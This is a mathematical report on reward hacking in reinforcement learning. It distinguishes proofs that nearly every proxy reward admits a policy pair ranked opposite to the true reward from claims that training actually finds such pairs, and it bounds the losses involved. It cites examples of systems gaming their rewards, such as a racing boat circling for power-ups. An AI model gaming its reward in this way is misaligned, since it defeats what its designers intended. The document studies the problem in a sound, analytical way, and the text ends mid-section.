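# Existence and typicality in theorems about reward hacking

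## What does it mean to say that a reward can be hacked?

In reinforcement learning, an AI program acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and learns to favor actions that bring higher rewards. The reward usually stands in for something the designers find hard to write down. Reward hacking occurs when the program raises the reward without achieving what the designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, and an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating on its own.

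People who train language models also use stand-ins for the quality they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones: a second model fitted to human preferences, an AI judge, or an automatic check such as a unit test. A check that covers only the final answer, for instance, gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

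Skalse and colleagues also proved theorems showing that a stand-in reward nearly always leaves room for hacking. That is different from the claim that training will usually find the hack, which readers often take the theorems to show. Distinguishing the two claims requires a few definitions.

### Policies, returns and visit counts

The theorems describe the world as a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that it earns,

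$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$ when the policy picks the actions, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

There is a second way to write the same quantity, and the theorems lean on it heavily. The visit count of a state and action is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes that action in that state:

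$$F^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that is certain to pull a certain lever at step 0 and at step 2, and never again, has a visit count of $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$ for pulling it. If each pull pays 10, the lever contributes 18.1 to the return. Adding up such contributions gives

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

So the return is linear in the visit counts. The environment and the policy determine the counts, the reward function assigns a weight to each, and the return is the weighted sum. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the return in the same way and calls the counts the "occupancy measure".

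Now take two reward functions in one environment. The true reward expresses what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the imperfect stand-in that training optimises. Skalse and colleagues call the pair hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

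An inversion is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. If a set of policies contains no inversion, the two rewards are unhackable on that set.

Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under either reward does not count as hacking. The size of the disagreement doesn't matter, so a true loss of one millionth counts as much as a very large one. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left the starting point and the learning algorithm out of the definition. They write that they "make no assumptions about the path through policy space that optimisation takes", because the optimisation of modern deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results vary a great deal from run to run.

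Two kinds of reward pair are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. In the first, the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies the same way, as the true reward and twice the true reward do. In the second, one reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, so it never ranks one policy above another.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot and three rooms: attic, bedroom and kitchen. A policy is a list of ones and zeros for the rooms that the robot cleans, so [1,0,1] means attic and kitchen. A reward is a list of three prices, and the return is the sum of the prices of the cleaned rooms. Suppose that the owner values all three rooms equally, which makes the true reward [1,1,1], but asks only for the attic, which makes the proxy [1,0,0]. The robot has eight policies:

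| Rooms cleaned | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom or kitchen alone | 0 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic alone | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and one other room | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

The pair of rewards is hackable because the proxy gives the attic alone a higher value (1) than the bedroom and kitchen together (0), while the true reward gives them 1 and 2. The eight policies form 28 pairs, and this is the only one that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. In the other 27, the rewards give the same order or at least one of them gives both policies the same value.

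Small changes to the rewards can determine whether an inversion exists. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is [1, 1, 0] and the pair is unhackable on these eight policies. A true reward of [1, 1.5, 2] and a proxy of [1, 1, 1] are also unhackable. But if the kitchen's true reward rises from 2 to 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (true reward 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true reward 3).

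Whether a proxy can be hacked depends on the set of policies as much as on the reward values. If the robot can act at random, the safe-looking proxy [1,1,0] fails as well. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. One that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The two returns rank these policies in opposite orders, an inversion that no pair of all-or-nothing policies produced.

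When trained on the original proxy, [1,0,0], a robot that starts by cleaning nothing can raise its proxy return only by adding the attic, which raises its true return from 0 to at least 1. If it starts with the bedroom and kitchen, the better policy in the inversion, adding the attic raises its true return from 2 to 3. To reach the worse policy, cleaning the attic alone, it would have to add the attic and drop both other rooms. The proxy doesn't reward dropping them, but it doesn't reward keeping them either, so the loss could still happen by accident. An optimiser that jumped at random to one of the four policies with the highest proxy return would land on "attic alone" one time in four.

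Suppose both rewards stay the same, but the robot's battery now lasts only long enough to clean either the attic or the other two rooms. Cleaning only the attic is then the only policy with the highest proxy return. Training therefore lowers the true return from 2 to 1 for a robot that began by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but still raises it for a robot that began by cleaning nothing. The same inversion existed before the battery limit. Whether it lowers the true return depends on the environment, the optimiser and the robot's starting policy, and the definition of hackability leaves out the last two.

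### Five claims

"This reward can be hacked" may therefore mean several things, and people who use the phrase do not always mean the same one. In rising order of strength:

1. An inversion exists: the proxy and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite ways.
2. Almost every proxy has an inversion with the true reward.
3. The path of optimisation crosses an inversion, so that true return falls while proxy return rises.
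4. The result is net harm: the optimised policy has lower true return than the reference policy, meaning the policy from which optimisation started or with which the designer compares its result.
5. Such losses are probable over the proxies, environments and training runs that people meet in practice.

Neither claim is about training. Claim 1 is the definition itself, and Claim 2 is roughly what the theorems on unhackable proxies prove when the policy set is rich enough.

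Karwowski and colleagues study one form of the behaviour in Claim 3. They call it Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In Goodharting, the true return first rises as the optimiser pushes harder on the proxy, then falls past some point. Such a run can still leave the designer better off. If true return climbs from 0 to 10 and slips back to 6, the optimiser has crossed an inversion. Stopping earlier would have been better, but the designer still gains 6 from the training.

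For claim 4 the comparison is with the reference policy and not with the peak. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this comparison. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) puts their condition in one line,

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy with the highest proxy return. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a definition needs such a threshold, because a language model whose training ends in mediocre answers has not obviously hacked anything. They also want the word "proxy" to mean something. Optimising the negative of the true reward lowers true return, of course, but no designer would have picked it as a stand-in, so they require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of the reference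 policy.

Using a threshold raises another problem, because someone has to choose the reference policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that the reference policy may already be good, so a policy that does worse need not leave anyone worse off than having no AI system at all. They prefer to measure from the value the world would have if nobody deployed the agent. They still separate harm from catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase falls below that value without causing a catastrophe. They also say that we cannot tell from hackability in the sense of claim 1 whether the trained policy is beneficial or detrimental.

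The five claims cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. If a run raises proxy return throughout and ends in net harm, true return must have fallen somewhere along its path, and its first and last policies form an inversion, so claim 4 implies claims 3 and 1. But we cannot infer a result about almost all proxies from harm in one run, or use such a result to infer what happens in a particular run. Claim 5 is about frequency, so it is neither true nor false until someone specifies which proxies, environments and training methods to count.

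Writers easily confuse these claims. Wang and colleagues credit Skalse and colleagues with formalising the regime in which optimising an imperfect proxy "strictly decreases expected performance under the true reward". That is claim 3 or 4, but the formal definition is claim 1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) is a careful paper that corrects a slip in one of the original theorems, but it restates the existence result as saying that reward hacking "is inevitable" on large policy sets, when the theorem shows that an inversion is inevitable. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) is closer to the mathematics with "exploits exist", but it omits the exception that a proxy equivalent to the true reward has none.

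The definition in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) is less accurate still. It says reward hacking "occurs when there exists" a state and action that the proxy greatly overrates. Adding 100 to the true reward everywhere gives a proxy that meets this condition at every state and action, but it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so a designer could optimise it indefinitely without loss. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) is more cautious, saying that maximising the proxy "can lead to" reward hacking if the proxy scores some bad output above the truly best one.

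The original paper contains both readings. Skalse and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", but shortly afterwards they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". This conclusion is defensible if "safely" means "with a guarantee that holds whatever the optimiser does", since a single inversion voids such a guarantee. It does not follow if it is meant as a forecast of what training will do.

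Reward hacks do occur in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that quite different optimisation methods have arrived at similar exploits, and infers that reward hacking is not specific to any one algorithm. This is evidence that inversions are more than a mathematical curiosity, but it does not show how often they occur. People write up the runs in which they noticed an exploit, and estimating a rate also requires counting the runs that had none.

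This report is about the step from claims 1 and 2 to claim 5. Skalse and colleagues saw that their theorems do not justify this step. They asked for later work to make realistic assumptions about how likely an optimiser is to encounter a given sequence of policies, and to measure hackability in proportion to that probability.

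## What do the theorems about unhackable proxies prove?

The claim that almost every proxy has an inversion with the true reward follows from one theorem and a little geometry. Skalse and colleagues prove the theorem for any environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and no unreachable states. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to that policy. The set of all policies meets this condition. By Theorem 1, if two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial there, they are equivalent there.

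Surprisingly, a proxy can be hackable even if it is merely coarser than the true reward, ignoring some distinctions but reversing none. Skalse and colleagues show this with a bell-shaped true reward over positions on a line and a step-shaped proxy. Suppose that the true reward is 0 at position A, 4 at B and 10 at C, while the proxy is 0 at A and 1 at both B and C. The proxy ties B and C but reverses no two positions. A policy that goes to A or C with equal probability has an expected true reward of 5 and an expected proxy reward of 0.5, while going to B gives a true reward of 4 and a proxy reward of 1. As with the cleaning robot, the two rewards rank some policies in opposite orders once policies can randomise.

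### Policies with memory

The proof is short if policies can remember what they did earlier. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on the set of all such policies, and that neither is trivial.

Some policy $\pi^+$ then has the highest return under both rewards. Among the policies with the highest true return, it is one with the highest proxy return. Any policy with a higher proxy return than $\pi^+$ would have a lower true return, so the two policies would form an inversion. By the same reasoning, some policy $\pi^-$ has the lowest return under both rewards.

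Now let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that tosses a biased coin at the start, follows $\pi^+$ throughout with probability $\lambda$, and follows $\pi^-$ throughout otherwise. Under either reward,

$$J(\pi_\lambda) = \lambda J(\pi^+) + (1-\lambda) J(\pi^-),$$

so both returns climb steadily from lowest to highest as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. For any other policy $\pi$, one value of $\lambda$ matches its true return and one matches its proxy return. If the two values differ, the mixture halfway between them forms an inversion with $\pi$.

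For example, suppose true returns run from 0 to 10 and proxy returns from 0 to 100, and a policy has a true return of 3 and a proxy return of 70. The mixture matches the policy's true return at $\lambda = 0.3$ and its proxy return at $\lambda = 0.7$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture has a higher true return than the policy (5 instead of 3) but a lower proxy return (50 instead of 70).

Since the rewards are unhackable, the two values must be equal for every policy. Each policy therefore lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so the two rankings are identical.

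### Policies without memory

The policies in Theorem 1 choose each action from the current state alone, so they cannot make one random choice and stick to it. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent moves along a hallway. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" produces an agent that picks a direction and keeps to it, whereas a memoryless policy that goes left half the time chooses again at every step and wanders back and forth.

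The proof therefore mixes visit counts instead of policies. There are $|S||A|$ counts, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions, but they cannot vary freely. The total count for a state has to match the ways of getting there:

$$\sum_a F^\pi(s,a) = P(s_0 = s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, F^\pi(s',a').$$

This is one equation per state, so the counts can vary in $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. A policy has the same number of free action probabilities. If a policy reaches every state, its counts also determine it, because $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the count for action $a$ in state $s$ divided by the total count for $s$. Skalse and colleagues use this correspondence to show that an open set of policies has an open set of visit counts. So the set contains a policy whose counts we can change slightly in any of these dimensions and still have the counts of some memoryless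 policy in the set.

The return is linear in the counts. Write $r_{\text{true}}$ and $r_{\text{proxy}}$ for the parts of the two rewards that lie along the available directions, which are their projections. A nudge $d$ changes the true return by $r_{\text{true}} \cdot d$ and the proxy return by $r_{\text{proxy}} \cdot d$. If neither projection is zero and the angle between them is $\theta$, choose

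$$d = \frac{r_{\text{proxy}}}{\|r_{\text{proxy}}\|} - \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\|r_{\text{true}}\|}.$$

Then

$$r_{\text{proxy}} \cdot d = \|r_{\text{proxy}}\|(1-\cos\theta), \qquad r_{\text{true}} \cdot d = -\|r_{\text{true}}\|(1-\cos\theta).$$

Unless $\theta = 0$, a small step along $d$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If $\theta = 0$, one projection is a positive multiple of the other, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way, including those outside the open set. If a projection is zero, its reward is trivial. The published proof reaches the same conclusion by comparing the flat surfaces on which each return is constant.

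The argument requires only a small open patch somewhere in the policy set, so discarding the unlikely policies does not help much. Corollary 2 applies Theorem 1 to the set of policies whose return is within some $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best, and to the set of policies that in every state take some action with probability at least $\delta$, for any $\delta < 1$. This answers the objections that a good learning algorithm never ends up at a policy with low proxy return and that trained policies are nearly deterministic. Each set contains an open patch because we can start from a deterministic policy (an optimal one, for the first set) and give every other action a tiny probability, and all sufficiently small changes to the resulting policy remain in the set. The set of policies within some small distance of a given starting policy also contains an open patch, so keeping training close to its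 starting point does not remove every inversion either.

The corollary does not establish how large the inversion is. If the set holds the policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best proxy return, any two of them differ in proxy return by at most $\varepsilon$, and their difference in true return could be large or negligible. Some realistic policy sets also contain no open patch. A neural network with fewer adjustable parameters than $|S|(|A|-1)$ can produce only a thin slice of the possible policies, and Theorem 1 does not establish whether that slice contains an inversion.

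### How many proxies are unhackable?

Theorem 1 is about pairs of rewards. To find out how many proxies are unhackable, we have to ignore differences that never affect how a reward ranks policies.

One such difference is potential shaping. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and add to the reward for each step $\gamma$ times the expected $\Phi$ of the next state, minus the $\Phi$ of the current one. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which has the same expected value for every policy. The other difference is multiplication by a positive constant. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies alike only if these operations turn one into the other. (They also allow a third operation, which moves reward between the possible next states without changing its expected value, but it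 changes nothing when we write rewards as $R(s,a)$.)

Shaping has $|S|$ free parameters. Projecting it out reduces a reward from $|S||A|$ numbers to $|S|(|A|-1)$, the same dimensions in which the visit counts can vary. All trivial rewards project to the origin, and all rewards equivalent to the true one project onto the ray from the origin through $r_{\text{true}}$. If the true reward is not trivial, Theorem 1 implies that the unhackable proxies are exactly the rewards that project onto this ray, including the origin.

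Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use this structure in *STARC* to measure how far apart two rewards are. They remove the shaping with a linear map, then divide by the length of what remains, so every reward on the ray maps to the same point. They note that the plain distance between two lists of rewards can be very misleading, since a reward with tiny values and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

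A ray has measure zero in any space of two or more dimensions, so the unhackable proxies have measure zero whenever $|S|(|A|-1) \geq 2$. A proxy drawn from any distribution with a density is therefore unhackable with probability zero. With 100 states and five actions, for example, the unhackable proxies occupy a single ray in a 400-dimensional space.

The exception is one state with two actions. This leaves one dimension, where a ray is half of the line. Every non-trivial proxy gives a higher reward to either the right action or the wrong one, so a proxy drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero is unhackable half the time.

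The probability-zero result assumes that the proxy is drawn from a distribution with a density, but designers do not choose rewards that way. An engineer who adds potential shaping to a known true reward to speed up learning always gets a proxy on the ray. The result also does not measure how far a proxy is from the ray. A projected proxy that points a thousandth of a degree away from the true reward counts as hackable, and so does one that points in the opposite direction.

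### Finite policy sets

Theorem 1 does not apply to a finite policy set, such as the set of deterministic policies, because a finite set cannot contain all the small variations of a policy. For finite sets, Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues gives the opposite result. If the set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any true reward there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

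The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict ranking of policies. Returns change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before they can swap places. At the first such tie, the reward gives equal returns to at least one pair of policies that the true reward ranks strictly, and it has not yet reversed any pair.

This works only if the path can avoid trivial rewards, which the original statement does not ensure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With two policies, a proxy either ranks them as the true reward does, reverses the ranking or ties them, and a tie makes the proxy trivial. The same holds for any number of policies whose counts lie on a line, because the slope of the reward along the line determines the whole ranking. The paper calls the correction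 minor, and the condition is easy to satisfy. A companion result of Skalse and colleagues, on proxies that only merge distinctions, also needs the condition because it too covers sets of two policies.

On an infinite policy set without an open patch, a proxy may or may not be hackable. Take three policies A, B and C with true returns of 2, 1 and 0, and a proxy that gives them 2, 1 and 1. On the set containing A and all mixtures of B and C, the proxy never reverses the true order of two policies. If we add the mixtures of A and C, it reverses some pairs. For example, a mixture with 30% A has a true return of 0.6 and a proxy return of 1.3, while B has 1 for both, so the proxy ranks the mixture above B even though its true return is lower.

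The proxies that Theorem 2 guarantees all contain a tie that the true reward lacks, and a randomly drawn proxy has such a tie with probability zero. A finite set of policies also makes more proxies equivalent to the true reward. Suppose that no two policies in the set have the same true return, and let $g$ be the smallest gap between any two returns. Any proxy that changes each policy's return by less than $g/2$ preserves the whole ranking. Changing every reward by less than $g(1-\gamma)/2$ keeps the returns within that bound, so the equivalent proxies now fill a region with positive volume.

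We can calculate the size of that region in a small environment that Skalse and colleagues use as an example. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1", which always succeed. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.5$. There are four deterministic policies. The authors find by computer that only 12 of the 24 strict orders of these policies can come from a reward function. The visit counts explain why some orders are impossible. For every reward,

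$$J(\text{always go to 1}) = 1.5\,J(\text{stay}) + 0.5\,J(\text{switch}) - J(\text{always go to 0}),$$

where "stay" remains in its current state and "switch" changes state at every step. If staying and switching both beat always going to 0, then always going to 1 must beat it as well.

Here $|S|(|A|-1) = 2$, so each projected reward is an arrow in a plane, and only its direction affects the ranking. Each of the six pairs of policies has a line of directions along which the pair ties. These six lines cut the circle of directions into 12 arcs, one for each possible order. If we draw all the rewards independently from a standard normal distribution, the projected direction is equally likely to be any angle. The arcs are about 24.1°, 29.2° or 36.7° wide, with four of each width. Two independently drawn rewards give the four policies the same order if their directions fall in the same arc, which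 has probability

$$\frac{4\,(24.1^2 + 29.2^2 + 36.7^2)}{360^2} \approx 0.086.$$

About 8.6% of random reward pairs therefore agree on all four deterministic policies, but 0% agree on all memoryless policies, including those that randomize.

To see how the agreement disappears, suppose the true reward is 4 for moving from state 0 to state 1, is 1 for staying in state 1, and is 0 otherwise. The proxy is the same except that it gives 5 for moving from state 0 to state 1.

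| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 |
| Always go to 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Switch | 4 | 5 |
| Switch, but leave state 0 only 79% of the time | 3.40 | 4.25 |

The two rewards rank the first four policies in the same order. The fifth, which is random, has a higher proxy return than "always go to 1" but a lower true return.

More policies mean more lines of ties. With 100 policies in the same plane and no two lines coinciding, there are 9,900 arcs. If the arcs were equally wide, two random rewards would agree about once in 9,900 draws. So although finite sets allow agreement, it can be very rare when the set is large.

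### Errors in the model of the world

The results so far compare two rewards in the same environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead studies an agent that has the correct reward but plans with an inaccurate transition model, which is a set of probabilities for what each action leads to. The paper calls two transition models exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

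The return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, so the proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over. The new proof instead uses how the return varies with the policy. The state values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the action probabilities, so the return is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities. If the two returns rise fastest in different directions at some policy in the open patch, a small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other, which gives an inversion. If the directions coincide throughout the patch, the algebraic form of the returns forces them to coincide for all policies that give every action a positive probability, and the two rankings are then the same everywhere.

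The result is a general theorem that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent returns have an inversion on every policy set that contains an open set. Theorem 1 is the special case of two rewards in one environment. The general theorem also implies that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition models with the same reward is exploitable. The paper extends this result to near-optimal and near-deterministic policies, as Corollary 2 does for rewards.

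Theorem 2 has no such counterpart. The paper describes a task with three policies. Whatever the transition probabilities are, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing and one earns something in between. All transition models therefore rank the policies alike, so every unexploitable pair is also equivalent. The paper presents this as bad news, but in this task a wrong model cannot reverse any ranking. More generally, returns vary continuously with the transition probabilities, so on a finite set of policies without ties, a sufficiently accurate model ranks every policy correctly, just as a sufficiently accurate proxy does.

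The paper also has a version that ignores small inversions. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each model puts the gap between the two returns above $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. No inversion of this kind exists on any policy set if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter, is at most

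$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this safe horizon is 11 steps. The proof starts from a known bound on how much the two models can disagree about the return of any single policy. With horizon $h$, the bound is

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

In an inversion, the two gaps add up to at most $2B$, so they cannot both exceed $\varepsilon$ when $B \leq \varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0.01$, $B$ is exactly 1 at 11 steps and about 49.7 at 100 steps, where it is nearly half of the highest possible return.

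No better bound holds for all pairs of models. The paper proves this with an agent that earns 1 per step until it falls into a state from which it cannot return. In one model the first action is safe and the second causes a fall with probability $\delta$, while in the other model the actions swap roles. For less contrived pairs, the largest inversion can be well below the bound. The paper reports examples from a search for exploitable cases among random transition models with three states and $\gamma = 0.9$. In one, the largest inversion was 0.66 and the bound was 8.79. In another, the largest inversion was 4.35 and the bound was 8.52.

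Requiring both gaps to exceed $\varepsilon$ excludes some losses that a designer would care about. If switching policies gains 0.1 in the agent's model but loses 1.5 in reality, an agent that maximises return in its model would make the switch, yet the switch does not count as an inversion at $\varepsilon = 1$. Within the safe horizon, the two gaps together cannot exceed $2\varepsilon$, which limits such losses.

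The safe horizon result concerns transition models and does not apply directly to a wrong reward, but its step of adding the two gaps also works there. If the proxy is within $\eta$ of the true reward for every state and action, any policy's true and proxy returns differ by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so at least one of the two gaps in any inversion is no larger than that. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 0.1, even though Theorem 1 still guarantees an inversion for almost every such proxy.

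## Why does the existence of a hack not show that training will find it?

For almost every proxy, some pair of policies forms an inversion. This doesn't show how much lower the worse policy's true return is, how common inversions are, or whether training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. A proxy can count as hackable even if the difference in true return is tiny and training never makes that move.

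### The size of the loss

Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the proxy is within $e$ of the true reward for every state and action. As noted above, any policy's true and proxy returns then differ by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how a limit of this kind also caps the cost of optimising the wrong thing. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true return and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest proxy return. Then

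$$J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi) \;\geq\; J_{\text{proxy}}(\hat\pi) - \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\geq\; J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi^*) - \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\geq\; J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*) - \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The outer steps apply the limit for a single policy, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy return than $\hat\pi$. With $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, perfectly optimising the proxy loses at most 0.2 of true return, out of a possible 10.

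The same reasoning covers a run that stops early, because the middle step only requires $\hat\pi$ to have at least as much proxy return as the policy we compare it with. So if training raises the proxy return from any starting policy, it lowers the true return by at most 0.2.

Losses close to this limit occur even in simple cases. Suppose one state has two actions with true rewards of 0.509 and 0.491, and a proxy gives them 0.499 and 0.501. The proxy is off by only 0.01 on each action, but an agent that maximises it picks the wrong action at every step and loses 0.18 in total.

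Skalse and colleagues suggest a softer definition that counts an inversion only if the two true returns differ by more than some $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, every proxy with $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ is unhackable on every policy set, although almost all of these proxies are hackable under the original definition.

The limit is a fraction $2e$ of the highest possible return, whatever the discount factor. Errors in the transition model are worse because they compound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 changes a policy's return by at most 1 out of a possible 100, whereas a transition error of 0.01, as we saw, can change it by nearly 50.

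The bound is weak because $e$ is the largest error anywhere. Suppose a proxy is exactly right for 499 of 500 combinations of state and action, but gives a reward of 1 instead of 0 for the last. Then $e = 1$, and the limit of 20 is larger than any possible loss. The actual loss depends on how often the agent can exploit the error. If the best policy that avoids the overrated action gets 0.9 per step, and the agent can take that action at every step, switching to it raises the proxy return from 9 to 10 and lowers the true return from 9 to 0. If the agent can take the action only once, after at least 20 steps, its visit count is at most $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, and optimising the proxy lowers the true return by at most 0.12. The boat in the racing game was in the first situation, since it could keep collecting power-ups.

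### The share of inverted pairs

Take two policies whose visit counts differ by $d$. As before, let $r_{\text{true}}$ and $r_{\text{proxy}}$ be the projected rewards, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The sign of $r_{\text{true}} \cdot d$ determines which policy has the higher true return, and the sign of $r_{\text{proxy}} \cdot d$ determines which has the higher proxy return.

Only the part of $d$ that lies in the plane of the two projected rewards affects these signs. If $d$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so is that part. The signs differ when it falls into one of two opposite wedges, each $\theta$ wide, so the share of inverted pairs is

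$$\frac{2\theta}{360^\circ} = \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}.$$

At 10 degrees, about 5.6% of pairs are inverted. At 1 degree, about 0.6% are. The number of states and actions makes no difference.

When the angle is small, the losses are small too, because the wedges lie next to the directions in which true return doesn't change. Suppose a learner proposes changes in random directions and accepts those that raise the proxy return. On average, its true losses are $\tan^2(\theta/2)$ times its true gains, or 0.8% of them at 10 degrees. If it accepts 20 independent changes of similar size at that angle, the chance that at least one is an inversion, lowering the true return, is about 68%, but the run as a whole almost certainly raises it.

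Real policies do not differ in random directions, so the share of inverted pairs can be far from what the formula predicts. For the cleaning robot, the angle between the true reward [1,1,1] and the proxy [1,0,0] is 54.7 degrees, which gives a prediction of 30%. Of the 12 pairs of all-or-nothing policies with no tie under either reward, only one (8%) is inverted. With the weak battery, which lasts for either the attic or the other two rooms, the angle is the same, but only two pairs have no tie, and one of them is inverted.

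Optimisers do not move in random directions either. The proof of Theorem 1 constructs its inversion by stepping along the proxy's direction minus the true reward's direction. An optimiser that sees only the proxy cannot aim for that step, because the step depends on the true reward. A small step along $r_{\text{proxy}}$ changes the true return in proportion to $\cos\theta$, so the true return rises whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. That gain is no longer guaranteed once the step reaches a limit on the visit counts, such as the rule that no count can be negative. There is also an argument that a strong optimiser seeks out the proxy's errors, as an adversary would. If so, the random-direction figure is too optimistic.

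### Proxies drawn at random

The set of unhackable proxies has measure zero, so a proxy drawn from any distribution with a density is hackable with probability one. This holds for excellent proxies as well as useless ones.

For example, in the environment with 100 states and five actions, projected rewards have 400 dimensions. Suppose the components of $r_{\text{true}}$ have a typical size of 1, and the proxy adds an independent normal error to each. With so many dimensions, the error is nearly perpendicular to $r_{\text{true}}$, so $\tan\theta$ is close to the error's standard deviation. The middle columns again assume that policies differ in random directions.

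| Standard deviation of the error | Angle | Share of inverted pairs | True losses as a share of true gains | Probability of being unhackable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 0.3% | 0.0025% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 3.2% | 0.25% | 0 |
| 1 | 45° | 25% | 17% | 0 |
| Proxy unrelated to the true reward | about 90° | 50% | 100% | 0 |

The measure-zero result applies only to the last column. If we picked the proxy's direction at random, we would nearly always end up close to the bottom row, with a proxy nobody would choose to train on. In 400 dimensions, a random direction comes within 80 degrees of the true reward only about once in 4,000 draws.

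Designers also choose rewards in ways that no probability density describes. A real number drawn from a density is an integer with probability zero, but people often write down integers. If the designer of a chess program wants only wins, and sets the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, the proxy is exactly the true reward.

The assumption is more plausible for learned rewards. There is no particular reason for a neural network fitted to noisy human judgements to lie exactly on the ray of equivalent rewards, so it is reasonable to expect an inversion somewhere. That inversion could still belong in any row of the table.

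### Averages over all problems

Researchers in optimisation have met a similar difficulty with the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns algorithms that search for a high value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that all such algorithms perform equally well on a uniform average over all functions between two finite sets.

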